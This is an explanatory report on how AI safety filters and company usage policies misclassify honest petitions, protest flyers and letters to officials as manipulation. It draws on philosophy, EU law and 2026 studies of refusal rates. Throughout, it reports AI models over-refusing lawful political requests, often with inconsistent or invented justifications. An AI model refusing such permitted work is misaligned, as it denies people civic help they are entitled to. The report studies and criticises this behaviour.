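# When safety filters mistake civic advocacy and protest speech for manipulation

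## What separates manipulation from ordinary advocacy?

Companies that run AI assistants and social platforms try to keep people from using them for political manipulation, such as fake grassroots campaigns or floods of messages from accounts that pretend to be unconnected. They rely on written rules, models trained to refuse certain requests, and moderation classifiers, which label text as allowed or violating or give it a risk score. These safeguards sometimes block a real petition, a protest flyer or a letter to an official. When a filter treats a legitimate message or request as a violation, the error is called a false positive. Few studies directly measure false positives for political advocacy, and much of the available evidence concerns related errors, such as platforms removing protest posts as hate speech or spam.

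To say that a filter blocked a text by mistake, one needs some idea of what manipulation is. In an invented example, tenants in a building of sixty flats have lived with black mould for two winters, and the landlord ignores their complaints. The city council can order an inspection, so the tenants' group writes three texts. The first is a furious petition about children who cough through the night and councillors who ought to be ashamed. The second is a polite template letter for members to send to their councillors after adding their name and flat number. The third calls on everyone in the building to gather at city hall on Thursday at six, and adds that forty households have already promised to come. Everything in the three texts is true, and the group puts its own name to them. They are civic advocacy, meaning open attempts by people or groups to win support for a public cause.

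### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) groups most proposals into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

People usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, so the intuitive starting point is to define it as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only influence that involves no reasoning at all, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. By that standard none of the tenants' texts are manipulative, but neither are nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail, which most people would call manipulative. If any non-rational influence counts, the petition is manipulative, since it mentions the coughing children to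 move readers as well as to inform them. But so are graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. One can widen "reason" to include appeals to emotion, but then one still has to say which of those appeals are manipulative.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer an influential variant, in which manipulation is hidden influence: people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The tenants do well here. A councillor who opens forty near-identical letters can see that somebody organised them, and the group's name is at the bottom. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that peer pressure and guilt trips are seldom hidden from anyone. Radim Bělohrad therefore moves the secrecy from the influence to the intention behind it, so that a manipulator always projects motives other than the real ones. On that version the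 template letter would fail if a rival property firm had drafted it to win the management contract for the building. (The nagging child, who plainly wants an ice cream, remains a problem.)

According to trickery accounts, manipulation leaves its target with a false belief, attention fixed on something irrelevant, or an emotion that does not suit the situation. Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. On this view, a tenant's petition about mould and coughing is not manipulative if both are real, but it becomes manipulative if its author invents a child in hospital. A tenant who sincerely but wrongly believes that the mould causes cancer is a harder case. For Mills, the manipulator has to know that the reason is bad, so this tenant is merely mistaken. Jason Hanna judges the fault objectively, regardless of what the speaker believes,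 so the same claim might count as manipulation.

Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that political messages have many authors, and this makes the template letter hard to judge. If manipulation depends on what the speaker thinks of the reasons offered, it is unclear whose opinion matters when one organiser drafts the letter and forty people sign it. Some members care about the paragraph on asthma, others mostly about the rent. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose conditions for honest persuasion Noggle discusses, asks speakers to offer only the reasons that convince them, and to aim at truth or agreement more than at winning. Few template letters and hardly any petitions would meet that standard. But Noggle reads the conditions as sufficient for the absence of manipulation, so failing to meet them does not show that a letter is manipulative.

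The call to city hall looks worst on the pressure account. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place manipulation between persuasion and coercion, and their example is a patient who is unconvinced about a drug but takes it because the doctor would otherwise be upset. A crowd outside a council meeting makes the mould harder for councillors to ignore, and the line about forty households presses neighbours who would rather stay at home. Noggle calls such appeals to numbers "social proof" and thinks they can be manipulative without deception. But counting all pressure short of coercion as manipulation would include every strike, demonstration and threat to vote for somebody else. Joel Rudinow's narrower version seems more useful because it counts pressure as manipulation only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that the target cannot resist. That excludes pressure on a councillor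 who worries about losing votes, since the councillor is responding to a fact about the voters.

Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argues that no single feature is necessary or sufficient, and Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, places influences on a continuum with no clear boundary between manipulative and non-manipulative ones. If Cohen is right, a yes-or-no filter must draw a line somewhere on that continuum, and reasonable people will disagree about the cases near it. In this report, manipulation means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, as opposed to open persuasion. This definition draws on the bypassing and trickery accounts. It deliberately excludes open pressure, because much of democratic politics consists of it.

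### Anger and judgement

A reader notices the petition's anger first, and quite possibly a classifier detects it first too. Noggle's examples suggest that emotional intensity is a poor guide to manipulation. Many writers treat the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, as a model case of political manipulation. Churchill's wartime speeches were also meant to stir emotions, but it seems odd to call them manipulative. Dowding offers one way to tell such cases apart. The speaker must really feel the emotion, and must feel it for the reasons given to the audience. A politician who fears that immigrants will vote for the other party, but frightens voters with talk of crime, fails this test. The tenants pass it because the mould they complain about is what makes them angry.

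*The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) makes a stronger case for anger. It begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, where James Baldwin described what slavery and racism had done to Black Americans and William F. Buckley Jr. replied, in effect, that bitterness about it would only harm them. Srinivasan grants for the sake of argument that anger often backfires, but argues that whether it is apt is a separate question. Anger is apt when its object is a genuine moral violation, when the angry person knows of the violation and is angry because of it, and when the anger is in proportion. Someone who is angry, rather than disappointed, sees what happened as something that ought not to have happened and calls on others to see it that way too. If that is right, an assistant that offers to rewrite the tenants' petition in a neutral tone is removing part of its content, because a neutral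 description presents the mould as a maintenance problem and leaves out the claim that somebody has wronged them.

Some serious philosophers object to anger. Glen Pettigrove, whom Srinivasan cites, argues that it tends to impair people's reasoning about evidence, and Martha Nussbaum adds that it alienates possible allies and worsens conflict. Srinivasan concedes that, to the extent that anger does impair reasoning, human psychology makes that harm unavoidable, but says the other harms depend largely on how people choose to treat the angry. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, accepts that an accurate appraisal of wrongdoing is rational on its face but still argues for abandoning anger.

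Even if these critics are right about whether people should be angry, that doesn't show that an angry text manipulates its readers. A councillor can learn from the petition what is wrong, who is complaining and what they want, and can go and look at the walls. The worry about weakened judgement is stronger when the emotion is out of proportion to the facts, as it would be if the petition whipped up panic over a small damp patch, but the trickery account already covers that case. However, nobody can tell from the wording alone whether the problem is a small damp patch or two winters of black mould.

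### The line in European law

The European Union's AI Act bans one kind of manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a), in application since 2 February 2025, concerns AI systems, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
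- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

There must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. Unlike philosophers such as Mills, the law does not require intent, so a system that has picked up manipulative techniques from its training data can fall under the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate people. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission cites their size as one reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

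The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as "presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions", within the bounds of transparency and respect for autonomy, and associates manipulation mostly with covert techniques. So a message can appeal to emotion and still be lawful persuasion. If an AI assistant had drafted all three of the tenants' texts, none would seem to meet any of the last three conditions. An assistant that used personal data to tailor a message to each councillor's private vulnerabilities would come closer, but significant harm would still have to be likely.

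The Commission's guidance fits politics only loosely. It describes persuasion as an AI system explaining its objectives to the person it addresses, with interests that align "for both parties". That description suits a shop and its customers better than tenants and a landlord. For political advertising, the Commission refers to a separate regulation, which requires disclosure of political adverts and explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target the adverts.

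The harm condition also excludes a good deal of real manipulation. Under the guidelines, impersonation can count as an attempt to distort behaviour if it actually deceives people. If the landlord's agents forged forty letters from contented tenants and the council cancelled the inspection, that might qualify, because mould can damage people's lungs. Forging forty letters about a bus lane probably would not qualify, so any remedy would have to come from other laws or companies' own rules. Both are examples of astroturfing, a campaign that hides its sponsor or uses fake supporters to look like a grassroots movement.

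The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court has had little occasion to do so. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recorded no announced enforcement action under Article 5. An amending regulation of July 2026 added two prohibitions to the article and kept the existing ones, as AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

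### Emotion, coordination and disguise

The tenants' case has two features that people associate with manipulation, emotional wording and coordination, but lacks a third, deception about who is speaking. Each feature can occur without the others. The petition is emotional. The template letter is calm but highly coordinated, because in a letter-writing campaign many people send nearly the same words to the same offices in the same week. The landlord's forged letters are also calm and coordinated, and could match the tenants' letters in tone, length and timing, differing only in that their senders are fake. One person can also deceive the council alone, by posing as a doctor to vouch for the flats.

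Of emotion, repetition and disguise, only disguise amounts to manipulation in the sense used here. Platforms use a similar idea in their term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which refers to groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. Without the requirement that they mislead others, the definition would also cover a tenants' group. Speakers who are honest about who they are can still manipulate by lying about the facts, but checking whether the walls are mouldy is a different task from checking whether the tenants exist. Disguise is hard for a filter to detect because a false identity often isn't visible in the text, whereas emotion and repetition are.

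### Where a filter acts, and how it can go wrong

The information about identity available to a filter depends on where the filter sits. A usage policy is an AI company's published rules on what people may use its products for. It blocks nothing by itself, but it gives the company grounds to suspend an account and guides the people who build the other safeguards. A trained refusal happens inside the assistant. For example, the model declines the organiser's request for a template letter because it has been trained to refuse requests that resemble astroturfing. If the request was lawful and harmless, this is over-refusal. A classifier around the model is a separate program that reads the request, the draft answer or both, and stops the exchange if the risk score passes a threshold. The organiser may then get an error message even though the main model would have written the letter.

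Platform enforcement comes later, once the tenants post their call to gather. The platform can remove the post, show it to fewer people or suspend the account. Removing content that does not break the rules is called over-removal. Platforms usually have evidence that an assistant lacks, such as the age of the accounts, their login patterns and their past activity. An assistant generally sees only one conversation and cannot see the letters being sent. It may get the same request from an organiser with forty real neighbours as from an agent who has invented forty.

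Whatever the layer, a filter that answers yes or no has four possible outcomes.

| | The message is manipulation | The message is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter blocks it** | True positive: the forged letters stop here | False positive: the tenants' real letter stops here |
| **Filter lets it through** | False negative: the forged letters reach the council | True negative: the real letter reaches the council |

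Two measures built from this table are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the filter wrongly flags (false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives). Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations (true positives divided by true positives plus false positives). A filter that flags ten letters, six of them forged, has a precision of 60%, but that figure doesn't measure how many honest letters got through or how many forgeries the filter missed. When manipulation is rare, a filter can have a low false positive rate and still have poor precision. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more forgeries but usually also blocks more genuine letters from tenants.

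Both measures also depend on someone deciding which messages count as manipulation and which as legitimate speech. A reviewer who holds the pressure account might classify the call to city hall as manipulation, while one who follows the Commission's description of persuasion would classify it as legitimate speech. The filter would then have two different error rates for the same decisions.

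## Which kinds of political persuasion do the written rules forbid?

An AI company decides much of this when it writes its usage policy. It can forbid a type of political activity, such as lobbying, even when people do it honestly, or it can forbid only deception. The tenants' group would get very different results under the two approaches. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, has tried both since 2024.

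### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from that June, barred users from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Another clause barred lobbying, meaning attempts to influence decisions by officials, legislators or regulators on law, regulation or policy. It expressly covered writing to officials and campaigning to sway the public on a specific policy. All three of the tenants' texts press a city council to use its regulatory powers, so on a plain reading the group could not have used Claude for any of them. Both clauses applied even to honest, openly sponsored messages sent in small numbers, so a parent who wanted help with one letter about a school crossing also counted as lobbying.

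In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic announced that it would drop the blanket ban from 15 September. It had thought the ban appropriate while nobody knew how AI-generated content might affect democratic processes, but users had complained that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules prohibited uses that deceived people, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. Anthropic gave no figures and did not mention petitions or protests.

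Anthropic's ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" lasted little more than a year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the September 2025 policy with the one that took effect on 12 November 2026 and found that Anthropic had removed the ban. Anthropic also added a section on deceptive campaigns. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The earlier policy already prohibited this, but in clauses scattered across several sections.

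The main prohibitions in Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* concern disguise. Users may not create fake people or organisations to mislead others about whether they are dealing with a human, where a message comes from, or how many people hold a view. They also may not intentionally conceal who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials. The landlord's forged letters break the first rule. A rival property firm that secretly drafted the tenants' template would break the second. The tenants comply with both, because they are real people and their group signs its own work.

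Three other clauses are harder to apply to them:

- Anthropic prohibits automated messages to voters or officials, at scale, that conceal their artificial origin. If Claude drafts the template and forty members paste it into their own emails, people are sending the letters, and the clause probably doesn't apply. If an AI agent fills in the names and sends all forty overnight, with everyone's consent, it might. Anthropic does not define "automated" or "at scale" in the policy. A line at the foot of each letter disclosing the use of AI would settle the matter.
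- The policy prohibits false or misleading health information and does not require the writer to know that it is false. The tenant who sincerely believes that the mould causes cancer would therefore break the rule.
- Users may not encourage "the disruption of electoral or civic processes". Anthropic's examples all concern voting. A crowd outside city hall disrupts nothing, but a call to fill the public gallery and chant until the council gives way could fall under the wording.

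The narrower rules cover some kinds of voter targeting less clearly. Suppose a campaign uses personal data to work out which voters are most afraid of burglary, then sends each of them a frightening message that is true and carries the campaign's name. The campaign hasn't hidden a sponsor or invented a supporter. Anthropic still prohibits products that use manipulative techniques to impair people's decisions, and its privacy rules might cover how the campaign got the data, but neither fits the case as directly as the clause the company removed.

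### OpenAI's ban on campaigning and lobbying

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has kept the broader approach. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, prohibit use for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", with no exception for honest campaigns. Anthropic prohibits users from discouraging political participation only if they use deception or intimidation, but OpenAI's ban on "demobilization" has no such condition. An opposition group that openly calls for a boycott of a rigged election might therefore break OpenAI's rule but comply with Anthropic's.

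OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* narrows the term "political campaigning" to generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that argues, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use OpenAI's tools to prepare internal memos, analyse data, brainstorm slogans and draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use the tools to produce or automatically distribute campaign emails, texts, posts or comments, to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a public chatbot. The ban on individualised and segmented messages applies even if a human reviews them before they go out. All these limits apply to every user, not only official campaigns.

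So a paragraph that is acceptable in a candidate's speech becomes a violation in a mass email to supporters. OpenAI's stated reason is that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI, not that campaign emails are manipulative. The company gives no number for "scaled", and some of its prohibited examples, such as posts and comments, mention no quantity. A volunteer therefore cannot be sure whether the rules allow help with one post supporting a candidate. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) listed "everyday writing" and translation among the things campaigns may do, which suggests that a single post is allowed.

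The tenants' texts are not campaigning under this definition because they don't support a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. But if the city held a referendum on compulsory mould inspections and the group wanted four hundred emails urging residents to vote yes, OpenAI would forbid them, even if every word was true and the group signed each one.

Lobbying is the bigger difficulty. OpenAI presents the help article as a guide to its rules on campaigning, lobbying and elections, but the article defines only campaigning, and the usage policies do not define lobbying either. In ordinary English, lobbying means trying to influence officials' decisions, which is the purpose of the template letter. Anthropic's 2024 definition would have covered the letter. The US federal law on lobbying disclosure is much narrower and deals mainly with paid lobbyists, so it would leave out a tenant writing to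 a councillor. OpenAI does not tell the organiser which meaning it intends, and anyone labelling examples to train a classifier on this rule has the same problem.

### The FiscalNote dispute

OpenAI faced this ambiguity in 2023. FiscalNote, a Washington company whose software helps clients follow legislation and contact lawmakers, announced that ChatGPT would make the lobbying industry more productive. OpenAI objected. The news site Semafor reported that FiscalNote then removed the passage and added a note that it would use ChatGPT only for "grassroots advocacy campaigns". Futurism's *This is what it took?*, which draws on Semafor's report, describes the episode as the first known case of OpenAI policing how another company advertised its technology.

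If OpenAI was satisfied with the new wording, it apparently distinguished grassroots advocacy from lobbying at the time and would have allowed the tenants' letter. But neither its current usage policies nor the help article includes that distinction.

OpenAI also told Semafor that it was developing a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that seemed related to elections or lobbying. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would flag a large letter drive by real tenants along with a landlord's forged letters.

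Kim Malfacini of OpenAI's trust and safety team described the aim of the company's rules more narrowly than the rules themselves did. Malfacini told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here", according to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Before the 2024 elections, PC Gamer's *OpenAI knows its tech might get misused in major elections* reported that the company still barred people from building applications for campaigning and lobbying "until we know more", a restriction that has since stayed in place through two US national elections.

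These rules became more important in April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities that the company tracks and tests for before release. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its specification for model behaviour, its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It therefore now relies partly on an undefined word in its usage policies to address a risk that it previously tested for.

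### What OpenAI tells its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. It guides what the model should agree to write, while usage policies govern what customers may do. In February 2025 it included a rule against facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views", as Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Later that year, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in a set of red lines reproduced on the Chinese developer site CSDN, committed the company not to let anyone use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation, or for "eroding participation in civic processes".

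On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, listed in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The value closest to political persuasion is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the overall approach similar.

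These principles come much closer to the definition of manipulation used here than the ban on lobbying does. None of them counts against an open petition, and the commitment on civic participation could even be a reason to help with it. In the new edition, OpenAI also gives an example relevant to the petition's anger. A user might later regret sending an angry email, and the model can raise this and help the user reflect. But the passages Mowshowitz quotes make clear that the model should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. By the same reasoning, an assistant could ask the tenants whether they want to sound so furious, but shouldn't make the petition polite without telling them.

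OpenAI's two documents can therefore conflict over the same letter. A model that follows the Model Spec might write the full template, and the organiser could still lose their account because OpenAI counts the letter as lobbying.

People who agree on principles may still disagree about individual cases. OpenAI compared the public's preferences among possible answers with the rankings of a model applying the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered in certain areas, including political content.

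### Google, Meta and the social platforms

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, in its December 2024 version, bans neither campaigning nor lobbying. It prohibits spam, as well as impersonation and misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes when the purpose is to deceive. Meta's April 2025 acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models similarly bans disinformation and fake online engagement. It also forbids users to represent the model's output as human-generated. It is unclear whether a tenant who signs a letter drafted by Llama breaks that rule.

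Meta has separate rules on inauthentic behaviour and spam for Facebook and Instagram. In 2025, the rules on inauthentic behaviour prohibited misleading people, or Meta itself, about who is behind an account, where content comes from or how popular it is, none of which the tenants do. Meta calls a deceptive operation of this kind coordinated inauthentic behaviour when fake accounts are central to it.

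The spam rule is riskier for them because it also restricts very frequent posting and sharing, whether manual or automated, and honest users can post that often. An organiser who pastes the call to gather into sixty local groups in an afternoon might have trouble, though forty neighbours who each post it once are unlikely to.

### The tenants' texts under each set of rules

The table assumes, as before, that the texts are true and signed.

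| Rules | Furious petition | Template letter | Call to gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Forbidden as lobbying | Forbidden as lobbying | Forbidden as advocacy for a position |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Allowed | Allowed if members send it themselves; **unclear** if an AI agent sends it | Allowed; **unclear** if the plan is to interrupt the meeting |
| OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 | **Unclear**: not campaigning, but possibly lobbying | **Unclear**: the likeliest of the three to count as lobbying | **Unclear**: it addresses neighbours, but in order to influence the council |
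| OpenAI, Model Spec red lines | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Google, December 2024 | Allowed | Allowed, unless forty similar letters count as spam (**unclear**) | Allowed |
| Meta's platform rules, 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed; **unclear** how many repeat posts are too many |

Only Anthropic's abandoned policy clearly forbids any of the texts. Most of the remaining doubt comes from terms the companies leave undefined, especially "lobbying", "spam" and "at scale".

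### Over-broad rules and enforcement errors

Suppose OpenAI blocks the four hundred emails about the referendum. The filter has applied the rule correctly, so the company would count the block as a true positive. But the emails are civic advocacy by the definitions used here, so the block is a false positive caused by the rule itself. Suppose instead that Claude refuses to write the template letter because it looks like astroturfing. Anthropic's current rules permit the letter, so the refusal is an enforcement error.

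The two problems need different remedies. Better training or a better classifier could stop Claude from refusing the letter, but would only make OpenAI's block on the emails more reliable. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it made a mistake in enforcing its policy. That helps someone whose text the rules allow, but the tenants with the referendum emails would have to persuade OpenAI to change the policy.

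A company's own error figures can therefore mislead. If a company widens a ban, some of its wrongful blocks then count as correct, although the same people still cannot get help. The reverse may have happened at Anthropic in September 2025. Any refusal habits that Claude had learned under the old ban on advocacy would have become errors on the day the new policy took effect, without any change in the model. Nobody can tell from the rules alone whether that happened, or how often any filter blocks an honest petition.

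Anthropic acknowledges that its filters can block requests its rules allow. According to its current policy, running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The company names two programmes through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, but none for campaign groups. In 2025 it reserved the right to act against accounts if it learned of a violation, but now, as Rijo points out, it need only suspect one. It has also added warnings to the possible penalties, so an organiser who is wrongly suspected would not necessarily lose their account.

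A serious argument for broad rules is that a limit on volume is much easier to enforce than a ban on hidden sponsors, because an assistant can count the letters somebody asks for. A company that prohibits only deception has to either let some forgeries through or train its models to guess from clues such as tone, topic and repetition. Those models may then refuse a petition that the company's written rules allow.

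## How often do AI assistants refuse to help with protests, petitions and political criticism?

In 2026, two research teams asked AI models for protest flyers, petition drives and criticism of governments. Refusal rates varied widely by model and by the country the request was about. In one study, models from US companies refused none of the requests set in democracies but about two-thirds of the requests to organise opposition to a government policy in China.

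The requests were lawful and harmless, so these refusals count as over-refusal. It is much less clear how many happened because a model mistook the request for manipulation, since neither team counted refusals based on suspected deception. The refusals they quote mostly mention the law, people's safety or a supposed rule against political material.

### Flyers and limericks

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March. The Board is an independent body that rules on which posts Meta should allow on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust but had no role in this research.

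The researchers chose ten places in two groups. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each place they picked four targets: a named leader, a high office such as "the President", a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. They gave each model seven prompts about each target and repeated each prompt five times. Of the 14,000 attempts, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

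Two of the seven prompts asked for political criticism. One mentioned a protest in the country and asked for a flyer criticising the target, and the other asked for a limerick satirising the target. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for the speech-permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. All the requests came from an internet address in Australia, so no model was applying the law of the user's own country.

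Few of the models behaved like the average:

| Model | Refusals, speech-permissive places | Refusals, speech-restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |

The Oversight Board does not give the same two figures for the other two models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1. In its data on individual places, Opus refused about 55% of requests in the permissive group, accounting for two-fifths of all refusals in that group. Someone who asked Opus for a flyer or a limerick about a British or Chilean politician had a roughly even chance of getting one, while Grok 4 Fast never refused.

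The Board's statistical analysis, which allows for differences between models, places and targets, estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places. But it covered only ten places, and the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27. The researchers also chose places that were either clearly restrictive or clearly not, so their results don't show what happens in countries that enforce such laws now and then.

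Taiwan was an exception. It has strong protections for speech, yet models refused more requests about it than about one of the five restrictive places. Averaged over the ten models, the refusal rate was about 24% for Taiwan and 11% for the other four permissive places. Opus refused 33 of its 40 requests about Taiwan, and Sonnet 19. (In the table that compares Taiwan with its group, the Board seems to have put the figures for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models beside the wrong names, since they contradict the rates in its text. The averages come out the same either way.)

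Most models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. The Board points out that a flyer invokes the possibility of public action, and some of the refusals explicitly mentioned protests. That fits the idea that models are more likely to refuse to help with organising than with criticism. But limericks may also seem harmless because they are jokes, and comparing two such different kinds of text cannot separate these explanations.

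### Opinions and violence

Three other prompts asked for a yes-or-no opinion: whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. Models declined 41% of the time for both groups of places. These refusals matter less here than a refusal to write a flyer, which denies users the help they came for. If an assistant won't give its opinion of the Japanese government, users can still express their own.

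When models did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places than in permissive ones. The Oversight Board found that the model's reasoning mentioned "risk" in 133 of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive places, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive places. Whenever either DeepSeek model answered the question about Chinese targets, its answer was that there were no good reasons to protest.

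The last two prompts asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and for a limerick depicting or endorsing it. Models refused 94% of these requests for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones. Some of the limericks might have been lawful satire, but a company has an obvious reason to refuse such requests. These requests also have little to do with the advocacy the tenants wanted help with.

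### The reasons models gave

AI assistants usually explain their refusals, and some explanations sound as if the assistant suspects manipulation. GPT-5 mini declined to create "persuasive political messaging" about both permissive and restrictive places. When asked for a flyer about Xi Jinping, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it did not produce "political advocacy materials". Opus warned that a flyer about the Chinese government might be "inflammatory or escalate tension", and called such work a sensitive political activity outside its role.

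Older models made the connection more bluntly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, includes a request to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, for a persuasive email encouraging atheism. Haiku refused because the email "could be considered propaganda", and said that its role was to inform people, not to persuade them. That reasoning would rule out even honest advocacy, including all three of the tenants' texts. In another example, Llama 2 refused to write a tweet in favour of safe and legal abortion, saying it could not promote or glorify abortion. These are single examples, so they don't show how often either model refused.

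Many of the reasons the Oversight Board quotes have nothing to do with manipulation. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy, although the user was in Australia. DeepSeek-V3.2 mentioned Saudi law, the safety of people associated with the flyer, and international norms against interfering in sovereign states. Llama 4 Maverick often wrote only that it couldn't help. None of the quoted refusals cites lying, invented supporters or a hidden sponsor as a reason.

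The Board warns that these explanations are unreliable, and its own results support this. Sonnet's stated reason for refusing to write a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey was a rule that applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump, all five against King Charles and four of the five against Gabriel Boric, then president of Chile. It wrote none against Xi, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro's responses likewise included the claim that it did not criticise heads of state, but it wrote every flyer requested against Trump, Boric, Charles and Erdoğan.

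The pattern of refusals is probably better evidence than the explanations. A model that refuses political persuasion in general should do so at similar rates for permissive and restrictive governments, as GPT-5.2 did (23% and 24%). OpenAI's rules against campaigning and lobbying might explain those refusals, although the Board could not establish the cause of any difference it found. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the requests to criticize restrictive governments but none about permissive ones, so a general rule against persuasion can't explain its refusals.

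### Organising compared with stating an opinion

The second team designed its requests to isolate what the flyers and limericks could not. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used paired prompts, which are identical except for one feature. They wrote 216 political requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen, all of them lawful and nonviolent, on 18 topics such as pension reform, voter ID and rules for public assembly. Three features varied:

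- The first was the setting. Each request named two cities in China, in a democracy such as France or the United States, or in a made-up place.
- The second was collective-action potential, meaning how far a message helps people organise or act together, as opposed to stating an opinion. Half of the requests asked for help organising a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting. The other half asked for help with research or writing that the user would do alone.
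- The third was the stance. The user either supported the government's policy or opposed it.

The researchers sent every request once to each of ten models, with no special instructions. Four came from US companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two AI reviewers judged whether each response was a refusal, and their verdicts closely matched those of two people on a sample of 480 responses.

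| Share of requests refused | Set in China | Set in a democracy | Set in a fictional place | Organising | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| US-developed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

All three groups of models refused organising requests far more often than opinion requests, and whether the request supported or opposed a policy made a smaller difference. Chinese-developed models refused 65.7% of requests to organise against a policy and 53.7% of requests to organise in favour of one. They refused 41.7% of requests to write opinions against a policy and 23.6% of requests to write opinions in favour. These models were therefore more likely to refuse a request for help arranging a peaceful rally in support of the government than a request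 for help writing criticism of it.

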